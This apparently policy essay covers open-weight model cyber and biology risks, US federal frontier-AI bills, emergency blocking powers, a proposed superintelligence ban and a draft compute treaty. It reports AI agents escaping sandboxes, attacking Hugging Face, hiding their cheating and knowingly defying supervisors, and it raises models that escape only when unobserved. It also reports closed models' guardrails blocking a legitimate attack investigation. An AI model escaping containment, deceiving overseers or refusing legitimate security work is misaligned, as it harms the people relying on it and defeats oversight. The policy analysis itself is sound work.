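AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results on ExploitBench, on which Astra later got a perfect score. K3 scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But The Decoder reports that K3's safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor other offensive work. A criminal may find a weaker model that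 always helps more useful than a stronger one that usually refuses.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. NIST found that its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, but they appeared harder to jailbreak than those of other Chinese open-weight models.

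Epoch AI tested the next version, GLM 5.3, on a more practical problem, attacking the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish fixes to its source code before users receive the update. The model worked backwards from these fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, which required only one click from the victim.

The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared with, but this doesn't show whether its answers would help a novice. AISI has found that frontier models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. If open-weight models are about as far behind in biology as in other areas, they will reach that level within months of closed models. Public institutes should test the biology capabilities of open-weight models directly,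 since a mistake would be irreversible.

### The case for publishing weights

Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack shows why open-weight models are useful. The company first tried to trace the attack with US models, but their guardrails blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, instead, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). An investigator has to give a model the attacker's code and commands, which a classifier can easily mistake for an attack. Junade Ali, a security expert quoted in the article, called the "overzealous security guardrails" deeply concerning.

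Developers of closed models can answer that programmes for trusted security testers solve this problem, and Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's programme. But a small hospital under attack on a Saturday night may not have joined one, and it could use an open-weight model without anybody's permission.

AISI documents the dangers of publishing weights, but it also lists benefits, including private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of AI safety research. A clinic that hosts a model itself can analyse patients' records without sending them to another company. Outside researchers can examine a model's internal activity, which few developers of closed models allow. Published weights also let companies compete to host a model. Ergo averages $1.41 per task on Amazon's software test, and if Amazon raised its price, another host could offer a cheaper service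 where the licence allows it. This competition also limits how much power a few AI companies can gain over everyone who depends on them.

Publishing weights also makes commercial sense for a company short of chips. Moonshot had to stop taking new K3 subscriptions three days after launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The same article quotes Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, who warns that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI has a stake in this argument because it would lose customers in such a world.

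The benefits are strong enough that banning all open weights would be a mistake, but they don't justify publishing every model. Defenders can use a hacking model to find and fix flaws, while a model people could use to learn how to make a pathogen more contagious is much less useful to defenders.

### Ways to reduce the harm

Testing before release is the most valuable precaution because nobody can reverse the decision once the weights are published. Testers have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of the company's High capability level. Amazon's framework calls for "maximal capability evaluations" before the company deploys a frontier model. It also describes controlled trials that compare people who have access to a model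 with people who don't.

The K3 test shows that public institutes can test a model before its weights are published. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised the weights. AISI's results for K3.1 Pro, however, came out about a month after the weights. Neither institute could have delayed K3's release if the results had been alarming. A law could require developers to give an institute several weeks to test any model above a certain capability, and let a regulator postpone publication if the results were bad. Mistral and Amazon could not ignore such a law, though Moonshot might.

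In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service, where it can watch for misuse, and publishes the weights later. Moonshot did this for about 12 days with K3.1 Pro. That is long enough to notice a popular jailbreak, but too short for software companies to repair flaws that the model can find. A delay of several months would help them more, but the developer would lose customers, and the delay would achieve little if a competitor published an equally capable model in the meantime.

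Moonshot also removed material related to cyberattacks from its training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without this filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model, K3.1 Pro, solved 81%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%. Filtering therefore removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the new training would have added to K3's score. Moonshot reports that an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so Moonshot met its aim on that test. It missed that aim on AISI's ranges, where K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5.

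Filtering training data will probably always be weak against hacking, because a model that writes and debugs software well has already learned much of what an attacker needs. Filtering is more promising for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training small models. This didn't noticeably weaken the models' other abilities, and they resisted later attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering wouldn't stop a user who already had the right papers.

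The remaining approach is to prepare for misuse. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as advance notice of which capabilities will soon be available without safeguards. Software companies could use those months to search their own products for security flaws with the best closed models. Browser makers could also send users fixes as soon as they publish them, which would remove the delay that GLM 5.3 used against Firefox. For biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order can check who is ordering and whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen. These checks work regardless of which model gave the advice, but only if nearly every supplier does them.

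## Federal bills in the United States

As of December 2026, the United States has no general federal statute on frontier models, and the American institute that tested Kimi K3 had no legal power to delay its release. The chip measures in the defence bill are the closest to passing, but they set no safety rules for models. Congress has several other bills, drafts and outlines on how developers should behave. The Trump administration has relied on executive orders, voluntary agreements and private pressure on companies.

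### Federal policy without a statute

President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some of its $42.5 billion in broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. An order can't repeal a state law. Public Citizen, a consumer group, noted in its *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* that the draft relied on lawsuits, regulations and funding conditions, and did not itself invalidate any state law.

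The clearest result so far is in Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order named. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop that law, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and within three days the court had blocked enforcement completely, as Jung (2026) describes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. State legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. Broadband Breakfast wrote in June that the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts, which doesn't fit Jung's account of Colorado. But Colorado agreed to pause enforcement before the court acted, so the case is weak evidence of how California would fare if it defended SB 53. In March, Axios' *AI+ Government* predicted that the California and New York frontier laws would be among the first targets, but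 California's is still in force.

In October 2026 Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The name matches the administration's habit of calling all AI "super intelligence". The force will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), but consultation creates no duties for developers.

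An executive order of June 2026 set up reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, but these are voluntary too. On 29 September Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord, which Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) describe in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that dismissed its auditor would not break any law. The accord says it may later "make sense to codify these steps".

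The government also influences releases less openly. In 2026 it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to limit access to several models. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a restriction on foreign users. Anthropic feared breaking it by accident, so it withdrew the affected models from all its customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" may be an exaggeration, but developers do face federal pressure without a published standard.

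### The proposals compared

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill based on the draft's frontier provisions. In September, Senators John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. On 16 October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. None of these proposals would ban superintelligence, unlike a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

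| | Obernolte-Trahan draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate negotiators (September) | Anthropic's draft (October) | SAFE AI outline (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Discussion draft | Bill in the House | Terms reported by Reuters | Leaked draft, to be revised | Outline, with text to follow |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers, with more duties for those that spend most on AI | Developers of the most capable models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
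| What they must do | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents | The same, with federal minimum requirements for frameworks | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Undergo outside evaluation; follow security rules | Adopt a framework; report incidents; disclose more |
| Who checks | Licensed auditors | Yearly auditors, plus licensed assessors for the largest companies | Disputed | Registered evaluators without a licence | Outside reviewers and the government |
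| Who can block a model | A court, if an attorney general sues | The Commerce Secretary | The federal government | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The federal government, in emergencies |
| On what proof | A violation of the act | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Under discussion | Proof of a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| State laws | Overrides rules on developing models for three years | Overrides rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides similar rules and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Lets states go further |

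The evidence for these columns is uneven. The two Obernolte-Trahan columns come mainly from the sponsors' summaries, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Senate terms come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays what two aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks told Reuters. Nobody had published the Senate bill's text by 14 September. The SAFE AI column comes from a press release, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the sponsors were still asking for comments when it was issued.

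#### Who is covered

The FRONTIER Act keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but adds two tiers based on spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A developer that had spent $3 billion but had $100 million in revenue would be exempt from most of SB 53 but would have a large developer's duties under this bill.

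The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are probably below the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so the bill would not cover them. California's threshold has the same weakness. Regulators could raise the bill's thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them as algorithms improve.

#### What developers must do

SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework but lets them decide what it contains. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements within 180 days, so companies could no longer comply by promising very little.

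The bill's list of critical safety incidents also seems broader. In the summary, theft of a model's weights and loss of control count as incidents even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, and perhaps the earlier escapes from its sandboxes. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, welcomes this because a company could no longer just patch the sandbox and carry on. It also warns that a developer can reduce the number of reports by training a model not to escape, or by accidentally training it to escape only when nobody is watching, and outsiders would see the same drop in both cases.

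The Senate negotiators instead chose a duty of care, which would require companies to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty could apply to a danger that no framework mentions, much as a negligence claim can, but developers would know less about what the law requires of them.

The June draft also covered job loss, which the FRONTIER Act leaves out. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have to estimate in its 60-day notice what share of the job losses AI caused. The Labor Department would also study aid for displaced workers.

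#### Who checks

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to get a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed assessor who could see unredacted records at any time. The assessor would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which Illinois's auditors mostly don't do.

"Good enough" has a surprising definition. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model should bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is:

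0.1 × $100 billion = $10 billion

If assessors only compared the two amounts, the model would pass. The company's customers and shareholders would get much of the benefit, while the victims might be people who had never used the model. The Under Secretary could perhaps correct this through the rules for assessors.

Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but it could still choose a lenient evaluator. Licensing would help because an evaluator that missed obvious dangers could lose its licence. But Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act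 on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Senators disagree about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* supports this on practical grounds. It argues that the government would have to do such checks at first, because no private market for them exists yet, and could hand them to approved firms later.

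### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, want developers to face one set of rules. Obernolte says his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the aim as avoiding a patchwork of state regulations.

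The three state laws on frontier safety share most of their wording, so that patchwork is still small. The argument will become stronger if states diverge, for instance if California adopts the "speed limits" that its attorney general wants. Catastrophic risk also crosses state borders, and a federal agency could hire specialists that most states can't afford. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal institute that helped test Kimi K3.

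The case against preemption is that it might replace state duties with weaker federal ones. California's duties already bind developers, and New York's and most of Illinois's start in January. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" in a statement that Roll Call quotes in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He said the June draft would turn the floor of state law into a federal ceiling. Some conservatives also oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

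Whether the public would lose protection depends on the bill. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours under New York's law. It would also have overridden any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The July bill is narrower and bars states only from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, though its sponsors make clear that they are targeting the three existing laws. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, while the summary of the July bill gives no end date.

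As written, the FRONTIER Act would replace the state laws with stronger duties and larger penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could choose to help enforce them. But if preemption began when the president signed the bill, and developers could wait for the 180-day rules before complying, neither the state nor the federal duties would apply for about six months.

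Anthropic's draft would be a much worse exchange. It would override the state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could respond to a new danger. After the draft leaked, the company's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

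Most of these proposals exempt "generally applicable" laws, but lawyers disagree about what that means. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* concludes only that such a law does not single out AI, so SB 53 probably would not qualify. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on old laws about business practices and public nuisance, so it would probably survive the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft might limit what the state could win, because it would stop state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

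The SAFE AI Act would set federal rules without overriding stricter state ones. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wants to leave room for her state's own safeguards. Companies would still face different rules in different states. The sponsors would also need support from an administration that has spent a year attacking state laws. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the administration as sceptical of "any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies".

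### A power to block models

A disclosure law lets the government punish a company that hides a danger or breaks a promise. But if a company discloses that its model is dangerous and follows its own framework, the government can't use that law to stop the release. A power to block releases would let it do so.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed version, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of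 up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

For example, a provisional order on OpenAI's Astra, issued on 7 August when the company warned about the model, could have run until 21 September, 18 days after the actual release. Government experts would have had time to test the safeguards before the public got access.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill from July, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Homeland Security Department could order them to use that ability, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). For open-weight models, an order would have to come before the weights were public.

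#### Speed

Even an emergency order may come too late. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended. Officials could have intervened in time only by acting on the earlier escapes, which caused no serious harm.

Blocking a model would take even longer under Anthropic's draft, because the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Judges can act within days in an emergency, but here they would have to settle a technical dispute from scratch. They would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

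#### Evidence

Officials may also lack good enough tests to justify an order. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules rely on evaluation methods that "do not yet exist".

To keep a final order in place under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to show that the danger exists and is imminent. OpenAI used a stricter test when it restricted Astra because it could not rule out a danger. A model whose risk nobody can measure would be restricted under OpenAI's test, but the Secretary could not keep a final order against it in place. The 2025 statement on superintelligence puts the burden of proof on developers instead.

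The threshold for harm is also high. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies only to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines much as the states do. The July intrusion probably wouldn't have justified an order. A lower threshold for short pauses would make sense, because a mistaken two-week delay does far less harm than a mistaken ban.

#### Political misuse

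A government could use a blocking power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this because the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk in March. Hashim interprets Anthropic's draft as an attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch.

That danger is a better reason to limit the power than to withhold it, because the administration already restricts models without a clear statute. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, conditions for ending each order, reports to Congress and court review. Federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act. They could still cite other grounds, so the bill would probably not have prevented the Pentagon's designation.

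A Commerce Secretary could also misuse the power by refusing to act against a company with friends in the White House. No other federal official could then restrict the company's model on those grounds. Licensed assessors would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but they couldn't make the Secretary issue an order.

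## Proposals that combine a ban with rules for weaker systems

Unlike the 2025 statement, two proposals to ban superintelligence also contain rules for weaker AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban one class of AI and require companies to get a federal charter for the class below it. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Commerce Secretary stop a dangerous model for 90 days at a time. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would ban superintelligence worldwide and put much smaller training runs under inspection.

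### How the Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from before the bill's introduction, describes a bill that would ban any system meeting either of two definitions. The first covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

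The sponsors seem to have raised the first threshold before they introduced the bill, from matching human ability to exceeding it. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system must now exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also reports that it must exceed human ability.

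| Text | How good the AI must be | At how much |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sponsors' early summary | As good as humans | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Bill as introduced | Better than humans | Most domains or tasks |

The three texts use "superintelligence" to describe very different machines. Suppose a model does the work of an average accountant, programmer, translator and laboratory technician, but specialists in each field still do better. It could count as superintelligence under the early summary, but it would fall far short under the 2025 statement, which would leave it legal as long as one living person did clearly better at enough tasks.

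### Whether today's models already qualify

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

Whether a model meets the early definition depends largely on which humans it has to match. The leading models of late 2026 probably meet it if they only have to match an ordinary adult. They can program, translate a contract and work out why a virology experiment failed, which most adults can't do. The evidence is more mixed if they have to match experts. Models already outperform most specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments, and Astra could break into a well-protected browser, which few professionals can do. But Anthropic, though uncertain, didn't think its Mythos 5.2 could yet replace the company's own researchers. Even if that's right, Mythos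 5.2 might still meet the definition, because a model could fail at AI research and still match experts across "a broad range" of other work.

The introduced wording is harder to meet, because somebody would have to list the domains and count them. Today's best models might meet it if the list consisted of office work, but might not if it included judging whether a sofa will fit up a staircase or calming a frightened patient.

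A court would have a good reason to read the definition narrowly. The bill also creates charters for advanced AI, and there would be little to license under them if every leading model were already illegal as a superintelligence. Judges usually avoid reading one part of a law in a way that leaves another part with no purpose. American courts can also refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and this one carries prison sentences. Existing models would therefore probably remain legal, but a company would be taking a serious risk by relying on that.

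### The pause, the department and the charters

The pause has a much clearer limit than the ban. Stan reports that it would cover work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same threshold the EU uses to presume systemic risk. The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

Nobody can say how long that would take. Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department's staff if it disliked the department, while a president who opposed the pause could hire quickly and issue permissive rules.

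After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a developer would also submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing the model to the public. Sanders and Casar want the department to monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, with advice from a board of independent experts.

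If these rules had applied in 2026, OpenAI would have needed a federal decision before releasing Astra and couldn't have relied on its own view that the safeguards were sufficient. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack is a better test of the rules. OpenAI never meant to release it, so requiring approval before release would not have mattered. The plan and the monitoring could have mattered if the prototype was above 10^25 operations, because an official might have asked how OpenAI would contain the agents. EU law is weakest for unreleased models like this one.

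Casar also highlighted a ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is much milder than a ban.

The difference is large, because existing models probably have some of these traits. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 when they couldn't rule out that their models would help with weapons. As for deception, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were doing what their supervisors had forbidden. If the bill prohibits every system with any of these traits, it comes close to banning today's most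 advanced models, and Reason's complaint is fair. But if the traits only trigger closer supervision, they are a sensible list of what to test for in AI below superintelligence.

The sponsors' summary suggests supervision for at least some dangerous traits. Under it, the department would oversee the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and only an actual superintelligence would have to be destroyed. But developers may not be able to remove these capabilities. When Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, the model kept most of its new hacking skill. If the department applied the removal requirement literally, it might have to refuse a charter to any model that programs well.

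People who break the bans or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. These penalties would deter a large company far more than California's penalty of $1 million per violation. They suit someone secretly building superintelligence, but a prosecutor would hesitate to use them on a developer that misjudged how many domains its model was good at.

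Neither the pause nor the charters would apply to models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and Casar stresses that the bill would not pause all AI. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and improve it by distillation, or wait until better algorithms made it possible to train the ability it wanted with less computation than the limit. The sponsors' summary mentions no new right for victims to sue, so Hugging Face would still depend on negligence law if a smaller model caused it damage.

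### A ban in one country

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

The Sanders-Casar bill also has critics who want strong regulation. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed it the day it was announced, before its text was released. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, gave the sponsors credit but wanted "a more measured approach".

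The word "permanent" is the easier part to defend, since Congress can repeal any law it passes. But the 2025 statement is better on this point because it gives the conditions for ending its ban.

A proposal that covers only one country has a serious problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which presents the draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their 2025 estimate fits the lag of four to seven months in hacking that the UK's AI Security Institute measured in July 2026. The strongest Chinese models are often open-weight. If American companies stopped and Moonshot didn't, the most capable model in the world could soon be one that anybody can download, and no American charter would apply to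 its developer.

The sponsors have a partial answer. Their bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Sanders has urged President Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on limits that include a ban. Casar has heard the industry object to a domestic pause without such an agreement. He says that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is true, but it is an argument for compulsory rules in general. Charters and inspections could begin without a pause, and the United States would lose much less of its lead.

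Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British legislators also have a bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which aims to prevent superintelligence in the UK and beyond. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law.

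### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues start from the problem of a ban in only one country. In their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition and recruit nearly every other country, offering benefits to members and, where necessary, imposing sanctions on countries that refuse to join.

The full text of the draft treaty, attached to Scher and colleagues' (2025) paper, defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This resembles the second definition in the Sanders-Casar bill. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets this definition, and the draft hardly relies on it. Instead, the draft limits training computation and treats anyone who exceeds the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

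| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, get approval, use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 on a model that already exists | Banned |

The formula from the first section gives an idea of what the treaty would allow. A model with one billion parameters and 1.6 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × (1.6 × 10^12) ≈ 10^22 operations, so anybody could train it freely. A model with 30 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 10^24, so it is roughly the largest that inspectors could approve. Every leading model of recent years is above that:

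| Model | Training operations | Compared with the treaty's limit | Compared with the bill's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | 4 times | Below |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10^24 | 5 times | Below |
| Amazon Ergo | About 1.2 × 10^25 (estimate) | 12 times | Slightly above |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.8–3.0 × 10^25 (estimate) | 18–30 times | Above |
| Grok 4 | More than 10^26 (estimate) | Over 100 times | Above |

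The first two figures are the paper's own examples. The authors deliberately set the limit below the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that nobody considers a superintelligence. They expect better algorithms to make each operation more productive by the time a treaty takes effect, and nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits made navies scrap dozens of large ships they already had.

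A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would hand over all its code and data for review. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical body could take copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24.

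#### Small clusters

To stop secret training, the treaty would allow clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips only in monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed they perform about 8 × 10^15 operations per second, so an unmonitored cluster of this size would need:

- 15 days to reach 10^22 operations;
- five months to reach 10^23;
- four years to reach 10^24.

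The cluster limit therefore helps enforce the ban on large runs much more than it helps enforce the other two limits. A laboratory could easily exceed 10^22 operations without telling anyone, and given some time it could train an existing model more than the treaty allows. The limit would also affect people with harmless plans. For example, three ordinary servers with eight H100s each in one university building would need monitoring.

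#### Limits on research

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI models more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. The proposal calls such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but argues that the plan would fail without them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as the proposal assumes, an ability that takes 10^24 operations now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100. Developers could then build a model with that ability without reporting anything. A single invention can also bring years of efficiency gains at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

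Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a graduate student developing algorithms on 16 chips would be far harder to find than a data centre. The restrictions might also cover research that helps with safety. For example, research into why a model deceives its users may also show how to train a better model, and an official would have to decide whether to allow it.

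### What the treaty does about existing models

The treaty is meant to preserve the use of today's AI. It would let companies keep selling models they had already trained, and let people keep running open-weight ones. Inspectors would mainly check whether monitored chips are being used to train a new model or run an existing one.

That does almost nothing to prevent misuse. By the earlier estimates, removing the safeguards from a large open-weight model takes about a thousandth of the computation at the reporting threshold, and distilling DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model takes less than a tenth. A criminal could do either without breaking the computation limits, then use the model to attack a hospital.

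The treaty would do more to stop existing models from improving. Turning DeepSeek's base model into R1 took an extra 5% of chip time, or around 2 × 10^23 operations if operations were proportional to chip time. That is twice what the treaty would allow for an existing model. A developer could fix faults and adapt a model to a hospital's needs, but could not put it through another round of training on that scale.

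The memory limit might also have the unintended benefit of confining most use of some large models to monitored facilities. A cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to be in a monitored facility even if its chips were slow. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so most people could run it only where inspectors have access. Mistral Large 4 takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so people could still run it in an unmonitored office.

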